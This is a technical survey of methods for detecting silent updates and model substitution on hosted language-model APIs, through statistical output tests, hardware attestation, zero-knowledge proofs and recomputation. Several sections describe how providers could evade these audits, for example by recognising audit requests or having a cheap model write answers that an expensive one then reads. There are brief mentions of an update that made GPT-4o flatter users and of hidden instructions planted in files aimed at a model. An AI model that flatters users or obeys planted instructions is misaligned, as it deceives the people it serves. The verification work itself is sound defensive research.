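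On live services, the test flagged two of four endpoints. One of the two it passed was a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, which had failed an MMD test in every trial. The researchers traced that failure to a missing space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time. A test can therefore easily detect a difference that doesn't matter to users.

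### Tracking the probability of one token

The rank-based test works only for models that the auditor can download. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require a copy of the model but does require the API to return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. These numbers contain much more information than the chosen token. If the probability that a reply begins with the token A falls from 70% to 65%, most replies still begin with A, but the log probability shows the change directly.

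The auditor sends a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest ones. These values fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the auditor repeats the request and averages the value for each token. The test statistic is the average difference between the two periods:

*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* before and after, and *n* is the number of different tokens that appeared. A permutation test can show whether *S* is larger than chance would explain.

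Kaplan had criticised drift studies for not stating the smallest change they could detect. Chauvin and colleagues measured this with TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model, some almost identical to the original. They scored each test on how well it separated altered models from unaltered ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, against 0.670 for the MMD test, at about a thousandth of the cost. It could detect a single step of further training on one example. It also reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the MMD test did so only when half were deleted. All the methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of the parameter-efficient fine-tuning that Anthropic listed among its hidden safeguards for Fable 5.

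The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which a user might expect to be the most stable because their published weights don't change. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. These replies make it likely that some of the suspected changes were real, but they don't confirm any particular one.

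The test found no change on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This fits the view that system_fingerprint can vary greatly without much effect on answers, although Ristea and Mavroudis logged that field several months after the test.

Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Access can also shrink without warning. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This made one-token checks impossible there, though they still worked through OpenAI's own API.

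### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

Most of the same team then developed B3IT, a test that needs only the text of the reply. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely and sets the temperature as low as the API allows.

A low temperature magnifies small differences between the tied tokens. If the model scores A at *z*(A) and B at *z*(B), the odds of A over B at temperature *T* are e^((*z*(A) − *z*(B))/*T*). An exact tie gives each token a 50% chance at any temperature above zero. Suppose an update raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, A's probability rises to only 50.25%, too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so A appears almost every time. If A had started well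 ahead, it would have appeared every time both before and after the update, and the test would not have detected the change.

The auditor finds suitable prompts by sending short random ones three times each and keeping those that produce more than one first token. Because computers round the tokens' scores and busy servers disturb them slightly, exact ties for the top score are common, although in theory they should almost never occur. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. B3IT fails if the provider hides the first token the model produces, as Amazon Bedrock did for two reasoning models.

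The auditor records 50 replies to each of five tied prompts, then later sends each prompt three more times. Three replies to one prompt would be too few, because an evenly tied prompt gives three identical tokens a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed. But the chance that this happens on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

B3IT scored about 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange, close to log-probability tracking. The best competing text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost. In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer model with 14 billion parameters. This is good evidence that B3IT can detect a real change of model, but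 the change wasn't silent because Together AI had published it.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Answers from the endpoint and a sample to compare them with, from an earlier date or a trusted copy | Under $1 for one audit in 2024; $146 a year if run hourly |
| Rank-based test | Answers from the endpoint and a trusted copy of the model | 100 API requests and 10,000 local answers per audit |
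| Log-probability tracking | An endpoint that returns log probabilities | $0.14 a year if run hourly |
| B3IT | First tokens from the endpoint, at a low temperature | $2.20 a year if run hourly |

The yearly figures use OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

### Why frequent testing produces false alarms

Someone who tests one endpoint once can probably accept a 1% risk of a false alarm. But an auditor who tests 100 endpoints every hour runs 2,400 tests a day, and the same risk per test produces 24 false alarms a day, or 8,760 a year.

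Real changes are much rarer than false alarms. In the 2025 trial, log-probability tracking found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, which would be 86 a year for 100 endpoints. Even if the auditor detected all 86, about 99% of the alarms would be false.

One remedy is to repeat the test after every alarm. If the two tests are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000, and the auditor gets a false alarm about every four days. But they may not be independent, since an overloaded server could distort both.

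Chauvin and colleagues instead set a very high threshold for log-probability tracking. They compared 24 hourly readings with the next 24 and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They chose these limits by judgement because they had no list of real changes to check them against. The 37 changes they reported were therefore large shifts, and smaller changes that the test can detect in the laboratory may have gone unreported.

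The B3IT team counted a change only if the answers were stable for at least four days and then different for at least four more. This filters out brief disturbances, but it could easily miss a change as short-lived as the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. With a handful of requests a day, it is difficult for an auditor to avoid most false alarms and also notice brief changes quickly.

### Substituting only some of the answers

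Many people reach models through resellers, companies that pass requests on to other firms' models. A dishonest reseller could charge for an expensive model but send some requests to a cheap one.

Partial substitution is much harder to detect than a complete switch. Suppose the genuine model in the earlier example gives A 50% of the time and the cheap one gives it 80% of the time. If the cheap model answers one request in ten, the overall share of A rises only to 53%. The auditor would need about 5,000 requests each time, instead of 50, for the gap to equal three standard errors.

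*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs a trusted copy of that model and calculates how improbable each answer's tokens are compared with what the model would normally write. Honest hosts use different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, which tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less improbable, so the method first finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable, and raises an alarm if there are more of these than the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

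With 200 requests, the test falsely flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. The team tried 16 combinations of advertised model, substitute and type of request. When the substitute gave 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16, with a median of 99%. At 5%, the median fell to 55%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

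The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model. For one host of that older release, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time on ordinary long answers, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model. Successive releases resemble each other, so the test may be poor at detecting when a provider moves some users to a new version without telling them.

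The paper comes from a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, which compared its own method with its own adaptations of the MMD and rank-based tests. Neither of those tests ever detected a 10% substitution. An independent comparison would be more convincing because the company has an interest in the result. The company has published a project page and reports its method's failures clearly.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

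An auditor can't run a trusted copy of Claude or GPT, but can compare a reseller with the official API. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with obscure factual questions that have numerical answers. Most models know the common facts, and a model's answers about extremely obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. The useful questions are between these extremes, where a model repeats the same answer and other models give different ones. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because the auditor only needs the genuine model to repeat it.

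The auditor generates questions through the official API and keeps those that get the same answer under different settings. Asking them again shows how often the genuine model changes its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 1.3% of 224 questions. To be cautious, the test uses the 99% upper confidence limit for that rate, roughly 4.4% here. It flags a reseller only if its answers differ from the official ones so often that a true rate of 4.4% would produce that result less than 5% of the time. One reseller differed on 5.4% of the questions and passed, while another differed on 13.4% and failed.

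In laboratory tests, the method detected all 155 substitutions that could plausibly benefit a reseller. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials with genuine models, nor in 28 later ones, but this is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. When Fang and colleagues added instructions such as a customer-support role, their method raised no false alarms in 30 trials with genuine models, while their version of the MMD test raised 29.

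Recorded answers were used to simulate a reseller that sends only some requests to a substitute model. The test detected the substitution 95% of the time only when a much cheaper model answered at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models. For a substitute in the same class as the original, the range was 22% to 55%.

Fang and colleagues, who work at universities, also audited real resellers, whose names they withheld. They flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, including two close to the threshold. Chance alone would explain at most one or two. Six of the seven claimed to offer Claude. Some platforms sold the same Claude model at two prices. The cheaper version of Claude Opus 4.6 failed on five of seven platforms, compared with one of seven for the more expensive version. Cheap substitutes would explain this pattern well, but so would extra instructions or other settings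 on the cheaper service. The researchers call the method a screening tool and do not accuse the resellers of fraud.

Running the questions once cost at most $0.24 for the models in the first test and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

### Asking a model to pick a number

Distributional fingerprint auditing uses even simpler questions. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the auditor asks a model to choose from a short list of items such as letters, numbers or colours. Models choose some items more often than others, and these preferences differ from one model to another. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with those from 1,000 earlier answers to each question from the official API.

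The comparison uses a chi-squared test, which adds up the squared differences between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. In the March and April example, the pooled share of A is 65%, so an unchanged model would give, on average, 32.5 As each month. The total over both tokens and both months is about 9.9, well above 3.8, which an unchanged model would exceed only 5% of the time. The method then combines the results of the five questions, giving most weight to the clearest differences.

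Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, and their audit clearly separated honest services from substituted ones. For the four models whose costs they analysed, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

An auditor can use the same counts to estimate what share of answers came from a substitute. If the genuine model picks A 50% of the time, the substitute 80% and the reseller 59%, the substitute probably answered (59 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 30%, of the requests. In simulations where the substitute gave half the answers, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200. The calculation assumes that the auditor has a record of how often the substitute gives each answer and that the reseller treats every request alike.

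However, the method often flagged genuine models whose settings had changed. DeepSeek's model failed at least 99% of audits after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under larger changes, such as a new persona. In such cases, an auditor who accused the reseller of selling another model would be wrong, even though something had changed.

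### What an alarm leaves unexplained

None of these tests can establish what caused a difference, because new weights, an edited system prompt and an update to the server software can all shift the same probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change in outputs, whatever its cause, because it can make research harder to reproduce. That standard is reasonable for researchers, but it covers much more than the material changes that count as silent updates. For example, one training step on one example is unlikely to matter to most users. An alarm is therefore better treated as a reason to repeat a safety test or write to the provider than as proof of a silent update.

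A monitor that detects no change can also mislead, because it checks only the replies to its own requests. A provider could make its filter refuse more questions about medicines without affecting the reply to "x". The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 would also have been hard to find, because Anthropic aimed it at so little traffic. Faults that affect few requests are hard to catch too. When Anthropic's routing bug misdirected about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, an auditor sending 15 requests a day, as B3IT does, would have reached a wrong server about once every eight days.

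Deliberate evasion is a more fundamental problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) analyses providers that compress a model, swap in another model for randomly chosen requests, evade benchmarks or limit the information they return. If a provider recognises an auditor who can see only answers, not the weights or the machines, and serves that auditor the advertised model, better statistics cannot help, because the answers in the sample really do come from that model.

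Ordinary-looking or freshly written questions make it harder for a provider to recognize audit requests, but nobody has shown that they prevent it. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knew exactly how it worked, and Miao and colleagues leave the recognition problem to future work.

An auditor can get stronger evidence if the provider cooperates. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor prepare a secret watermark for each model before it goes into service. The provider would add the watermark to the short summaries of reasoning that some models show alongside their answers, and the auditor could later check for it with a secret key. The method reliably distinguished models of different families and sizes, but heavy rewriting could weaken the signal. The watermark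 also covers only the summary, so a provider could have the advertised model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

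## How can a provider prove which model produced an output?

A cooperating provider can offer stronger evidence than its answers alone. It could run the model on a chip that signs a statement of what it loaded, attach a mathematical proof to each answer, or let somebody who holds the weights rerun a sample of requests.

### Hardware that signs what it loaded

Some processors can set aside a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts this area's memory so that the operating system and the company running the machine can't read or alter it. When software starts inside the TEE, the processor computes a hash, called a measurement, of the code and data. It then signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, producing a signed statement called an attestation.

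A verifier first sends the machine a random number, which the processor includes in its signed attestation. This stops the provider from reusing an old attestation. The verifier then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the random number matches the one sent, and that the measurement matches an approved value.

So far this shows only which software started. To link that software to its answers, the software inside the TEE creates a new signing key, which the attestation certifies, and signs each answer with that key. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that any change to the measured configuration would produce a different attestation. A provider that tuned a new version to answer every test question as the old one did would still have to show a new measurement.

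### An example: scoring grant applications

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, works through such a system for a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't write to please the model. But a rejected applicant has a fair claim to know that the agency used the approved model and rubric. The design has five steps:

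1. When the agency adopts its policy, it publishes a reference manifest, a signed list of hashes for the approved model, rubric, prompt template and serving software.
2. When an application arrives, the agency records a hash of the original file. It then strips out hidden text and metadata, which might contain instructions aimed at the model, and hashes the cleaned version too.
3. The processor measures the model, rubric, prompt and software as the TEE starts, and signs the result. An independent verifier compares the measurement with the manifest.
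4. Inside the TEE, software checks the cleaned application against its hash, adds the prompt and rubric, and hashes the complete input. It then runs the model and hashes the output.
5. The TEE obtains a timestamp from an outside authority and signs the hashes, attestation, timestamp and output as one package.

Suppose an applicant gets 62 points and suspects an official lowered the score. An appeals board can check the signature on the package. If the model gave 72 and someone changed the score afterwards, the check fails. If the agency used last year's rubric by mistake, the measurement doesn't match the manifest. The board can also hash the applicant's copy of the file to check whether the agency scored the right document.

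The board still can't tell whether 62 was a fair score, as Bicakci acknowledges. Scores from a badly calibrated model or a poor rubric would have equally valid signatures.

Step 2 also has a weak point, because the cleaning happens outside the TEE. If the cleaning software dropped the budget table, the model would never read it, yet every later signature would be valid. The board could run the same software on the original file and compare hashes. That would expose an official who had cut the table by hand, but a bug in the software would drop the table again and produce the same hash. Someone would have to read the cleaned text to find the bug.

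The agency also decides what goes into the manifest. Bicakci would rather have a regulator or another independent body keep it, since an agency that checks itself against its own list has a conflict of interest.

The paper proposes a design but reports no working system and gives no figure for the slowdown. Bicakci expects the slowdown to depend on factors such as memory use, input length and how often the agency starts a new TEE, and advises agencies to measure it on their own systems.

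### Who has to be honest?

Attestation is already in commercial use. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a model inside a TEE and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from Apple's devices, works similarly. A device sends its request only to a server that can attest to running software from a public list. In the survey *Verifiable AI Inference*, dcolley (2026) considers the protected modes of Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips the practical route, and mentions a company, Tinfoil, that includes a commitment to the weights in the measurement.

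Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer to guard its keys, write sound firmware and run its checking service honestly. Researchers have also shown that attackers with physical access to a server can defeat the protection on some processors.

Physical access matters more here than in most uses of TEEs. A bank that rents a protected server wants to keep its data from the cloud company, which has little reason to attack its own machines. A user who wants to know which model answered is checking the provider's honesty, and the provider may own the building where the server runs. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore assume that the provider sets the system up honestly, and warn that attestation offers no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation infrastructure. They also think that commercial deployment would need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering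 and a key-management system, which doesn't yet exist for AI.

A provider may also use chips that don't support attestation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) argues that attestation ties a service to particular graphics processors and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic was serving some Claude requests from TPUs during the faults of August 2025, so it couldn't have covered all its traffic with attestation.

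### Proving a calculation without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For a language model, the proof shows that the model with a particular published commitment produces a given answer to a given prompt, while keeping the model's weights secret.

It may seem odd that anyone could check billions of calculations without repeating them. But checking a result is often much cheaper than computing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. If a provider claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, a checker can pick a list of random numbers *r* and test whether

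*C* × *r* = *A* × (*B* × *r*)

Multiplying two 5,000 by 5,000 grids the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications, while the test takes 75 million. If each number in *r* is drawn from a billion possible values, a wrong product has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing.

In this simple version, the checker needs to see *A* and *B*. Zero-knowledge systems use related random checks but keep the weights hidden. The provider commits to its weights once, before it answers anything, and then commits to the intermediate results for each answer. A hash of those commitments determines the random numbers, so the provider can't choose convenient ones. The provider then publishes the check results in a disguised form that lets anyone confirm they agree with the commitments and the visible answer.

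The user has to trust only the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, not the provider or the manufacturer of its chips. The drawback has always been how long a proof takes to produce. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (weights). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that, at that rate, a 2,000-token answer would need about 18 days.

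That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, which seems too pessimistic, because a single pass can cover a whole finished text. *Sable* (2026), which presents a newer proof system, puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. That figure matches the 803 seconds only if they covered about 2,000 tokens, in which case proving the answer would take 13 minutes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) supports this reading. Its rerun of zkLLM's public code on a 2,048-token input implied about 25 minutes for a 32-layer model, on slower equipment and with made-up weights.

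### FlashProve

In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold such proofs, and judged the costs orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

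The team tested FlashProve on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and the computation needed for a proof depends mainly on the smaller number. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, one H100 graphics processor proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and a user can check it on an ordinary processor in 17 to 21 seconds.

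The speed of 110 tokens a second applies to batched requests. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that a batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes, while a single request runs at 17.41 tokens a second. A user who wanted a proof immediately would therefore wait about a minute.

Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load the team tested. Song specifies that the comparison is with prefill, the mode in which a model reads a finished text. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that prefill is three to five times as fast as writing, so the overhead relative to writing an answer may be closer to 14 to 24 times. A service that handled a billion tokens a day would need about 105 extra H100s for the proofs, and every million full-length requests would produce nearly 19 terabytes of proofs.

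FlashProve also has a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, which many system prompts alone would exceed. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable announced a system with a 16,000-token limit in August 2026, but Attestable describes its benchmarks as early results.

Software errors could undermine any of these proofs. Anthropic's team wrote one of FlashProve's two verifiers in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the protocol's security theorem. The other verifier, which is faster and meant for daily use, agreed with it on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe exactly the same system. People still have to compare them by hand.

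FlashProve remains a research project. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

### Is the proved model the one that ran?

Song raises a more basic objection. FlashProve and similar systems prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because proofs handle those much better than the rounded decimals that providers' software uses. The two versions nearly always agree, but they can produce different text when the output is long or when two tokens are almost tied. If the served model writes "yes" and the whole-number version would have written "no", an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave. The provider could serve the whole-number version, but that would mean changing its service to suit the proof.

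Song's own design records intermediate results while the model runs, without changing the provider's software. It then checks randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, allowing a small rounding error in each. In tests on five models, the checks rejected none of the more than 3.8 million honestly computed pieces.

The resulting guarantee is looser because, at the default setting, a provider could skip just under half the calculation for every answer, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as using a smaller model or compressing all the weights, alter more than half the work. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and make each proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

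*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another method that checks only samples of the calculation. Committing to every intermediate value takes 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the proof takes about 12 milliseconds. In the paper's measurements, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters, and checking that proof took 2.36 seconds.

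| System | Largest model or test reported | Speed of proving | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for about 2,000 tokens | 183 kB for a model with 7 billion parameters | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion in use per token | 110 tokens a second | 18.78 MB | Yes |
| *Sable* (2026) | 32 billion parameters | Roughly 40 to 65 tokens a second | Not compared here | No |
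| FlashProve-Next (2026) | 0.6 billion parameters for a full-strength proof | 450 seconds for one proof | 8 MiB | Designed to, but part of the security argument is unfinished |

The speeds were measured on different hardware. *Sable* requires roughly as much computation per parameter as FlashProve, but it doesn't yet offer zero knowledge, so a company that keeps its weights secret couldn't use it to prove outputs to the public.

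### Rerunning requests with the same random numbers

An auditor who has the weights can rerun a request and compare the results, but two runs of the same model often differ because of random sampling and rounding. Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, removes the randomness from sampling and allows for small differences from rounding.

The same seed always gives the same random numbers. Common serving software adds one of these numbers to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the model scores "yes" at 2.0 and "no" at 1.9, and the seed gives −0.3 for "yes" and +0.5 for "no". At a temperature of 1, the totals are 1.7 and 2.4, so the software writes "no". An auditor with the same model and seed should also get "no", even though "yes" had the higher score from the model.

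If the provider's answer contains "yes" at that point, the auditor calculates how far it falls short:

gap = (score of auditor's token + *T* × its random number) − (score of provider's token + *T* × its random number)

Here *T* is the temperature, and the gap is 2.4 − 1.7 = 0.7. Rounding can't plausibly explain a gap this large, though it could explain a gap between totals of 2.400 and 2.399.

The auditor feeds the provider's finished text into the model and calculates which token the model would have picked at each position. Because the model doesn't write a new answer, one mismatched token doesn't derail the comparison at later positions, and the auditor can process the tokens in parallel (prefill), which is faster than generating them one at a time. The auditor then measures the gap between the model's scores for its own pick and the provider's token, caps very large gaps, and averages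 them over many tokens. It compares this average with those from honest runs on various machines.

In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens from honest runs matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected compression to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of the intermediate results that a model stores for earlier text. Detecting small changes takes a lot of text because an altered model still picks the same token more than 95% of the time.

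The test's sensitivity also depends on how much variation the auditor accepts as honest. With one Qwen model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to detect when the comparison allowed for several types of graphics processor, but not when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider. Running the same weights in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, another serving program, caused differences about as large as those caused by compressing stored results, so someone has to decide before the test whether those two setups count as the same service.

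### TOPLOC and fingerprints of the calculation

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal calculations instead of its choice of tokens. While the model generates text, the provider records the 128 largest values in its final layer, along with their positions, and encodes them compactly. An auditor with the weights later runs the text through the model and compares the values.

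*TOPLOC* reports that this caught every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false positives. Karvonen and colleagues disagree about precision, saying that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantization. But when they tuned the threshold to each setup, they could detect 4-bit compression from TOPLOC's fingerprints after very few tokens. The fingerprints thus seem to hold enough information, and the dispute is mostly about where to set the threshold.

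Activation-DiFR combines a model's internal values into a shorter list using random weights that the provider and the verifier both know. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. In the hardest comparison, where the two used different processors, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

Unlike Token-DiFR, fingerprints of this kind show only that the advertised model processed the text, not that it generated it. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model, run the finished answer through the advertised model, and record valid fingerprints.

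A provider could have a cheap model write the output and the expensive model only read it. If reading (prefill) costs a fifth to a third as much as writing, as Karvonen and colleagues estimate, and the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the expensive one, this would cost 30% to 43% as much as writing the output with the expensive model. That suggests the trick could be worthwhile, though they think it would have little point because the provider would still pay to run the expensive model. A shared seed prevents it, since the cheap model's words would often differ from those the expensive model would have picked.

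### Who can rerun the requests?

Users of closed models can't use these methods, because they don't have the weights. An auditor or regulator might get access to them, but would also need the seed, the code that picks tokens, and the full prompt, including the user's private messages and any hidden instructions. Users would have to trust the auditor to protect their conversations and report the results honestly.

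Anyone can rerun requests to an open model, and at temperature 0 they don't need the random seed. But a dishonest host could run the advertised model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at every other setting.

Providers could also run these checks on their own systems. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that picked 1% of tokens at random from the few most likely candidates, ignoring the model's scores. This resembles the 2025 fault that made Claude drop its most probable token. On a Llama model, Token-DiFR detected the simulated fault from a modest amount of text. On the Qwen model, the team couldn't detect the mildest form of the fault with an ordinary average and needed a version that gave more weight to rare, large gaps. With such a monitor, Anthropic might have found its fault before so many users complained.

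### How many answers are enough?

An auditor can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If a share *p* of answers came from another model and the auditor checks *n* answers, the chance that the sample contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 300 checks, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, 3/*p* checks give a 95% chance of including at least one answer from another model.

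| Share of answers from another model | Chance that 300 checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically zero | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.8%, as when Anthropic's routing bug began | 9.0% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |

The number of checks an audit needs depends on how rare substitutions are, and hardly at all on how many answers the service gives. A large provider could therefore afford a good audit more easily than a small one.

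These figures assume that checks catch every substitute and never flag a genuine answer. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an audit of 300 answers with three substitutes would produce about three true alarms and three false ones, and the auditor would have to examine all six more closely. Averaging all 300 answers wouldn't help much, because the 297 genuine answers would obscure the difference in the other three. A substitute therefore has to differ enough from the advertised model to be detectable from a single answer.

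The provider also has to commit to its answers, for instance by publishing a hash of the day's output, before the auditor chooses the sample. Otherwise the provider could run only the sampled requests on the genuine model.

Sampling could make zero-knowledge proofs practical as well. If a provider had to prove only one answer in a thousand, FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time would fall to an average of 7% to 9%. The public could then check a closed model without seeing its weights. Most users would get no proof of their own answer, though, so someone harmed by one bad reply might have no proof to show a court.

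Song's system needs far more certainty than an auditor who draws 300 answers, because a hash of the provider's own data picks the sample. A dishonest provider could keep changing the data slightly in private until the sample missed the altered work. If half the work is altered, the probability that all 105 checks in one group miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of success would be about one in two trillion.

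### Filters, routers and prompts outside the boundary

All these methods cover only the parts of the service that the provider measured, committed to or gave the auditor. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together gets an answer that also depends on everything around the model:

- **Router:** a router might send the question to a smaller model. That model's attestation or proof would be perfectly valid, so the user would notice only by comparing its hash with that of the model they had asked for.
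- **Hidden instructions:** the provider might add "avoid medical detail" to the question. A proof about the weights alone would still hold. The provider would have to commit to the hidden text too, so that it couldn't change the text unnoticed.
- **Search:** a proof that covers the full input can show that the model read a certain web page. It can't show that the page was accurate, or why the search engine ranked it first.
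- **Output filter:** a filter might replace the answer with a refusal. The refusal would then have no valid signature or proof, which a careful user could notice, but the user wouldn't learn what the model had written.

The hidden safeguards that Anthropic planned for Claude Fable 5 are a harder test of these methods. Steering vectors and small sets of extra weights change the calculation itself, so a zero-knowledge proof would fail unless the provider had committed to them as part of the model. A TEE might miss them because the processor measures what is present at the start. If the software loads an extra file later, the measurement doesn't change unless the provider built the software to hash that file too.

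Providers can extend verification beyond the model's weights. In Song's design, the provider also commits to hidden prompts, templates and the rule for picking tokens. Separate classifiers and models that summarise reasoning are covered only if the provider commits to each of them too. A TEE makes broader coverage easier because it runs ordinary software and can hold the router and filters alongside the model. Attestation is therefore the more practical way to cover the whole served configuration, though it provides weaker evidence about the weights than a mathematical proof does.

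### Is it the model that somebody tested?

Even a perfect proof that the model with hash 7f3a wrote an answer is of little use to someone reading a safety report that mentions only "GPT-5", so the report has to name the same hash. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research meeting, describes proving which version is running as feasible with current methods. It says one of the main benefits is that an auditor could tell whether outside evaluators had tested the running model or a modified one.

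Naming a hash isn't quite enough either, because an evaluator using an ordinary API would have to take it on trust, as Replicate's customers do. To know that the tests reached the model with that hash, the evaluator would also need attestations or proofs for the test answers. Bicakci describes earlier work on "attestable audits", which runs safety tests inside a TEE for this reason.

The hashes also have to be of the same kind. A weights file has a SHA-256 hash, but a proof system may convert the weights to whole numbers and commit to them in its own format, which produces an unrelated value. Somebody who holds the weights would have to confirm that both values come from the same model and publish them together.

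Even when the formats match, fixing a typo in a measured system prompt changes the measurement, so it no longer matches the one in the safety report. Someone then has to decide whether the change matters enough to repeat the tests.

| | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proof | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check | Anyone with the attestation, the approved hashes and the manufacturer's certificates | Anyone with the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof | Only someone with the weights and full prompt, plus the seed for Token-DiFR |
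| Whom the user must trust | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever has physical control of the machine | The cryptography and the authors of the checking software | The auditor, and whoever picks the sample |
| Cost | Suitable chips, engineering work and a slowdown that depends on the workload | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of prefill with FlashProve | One prefill pass for each answer in the sample |
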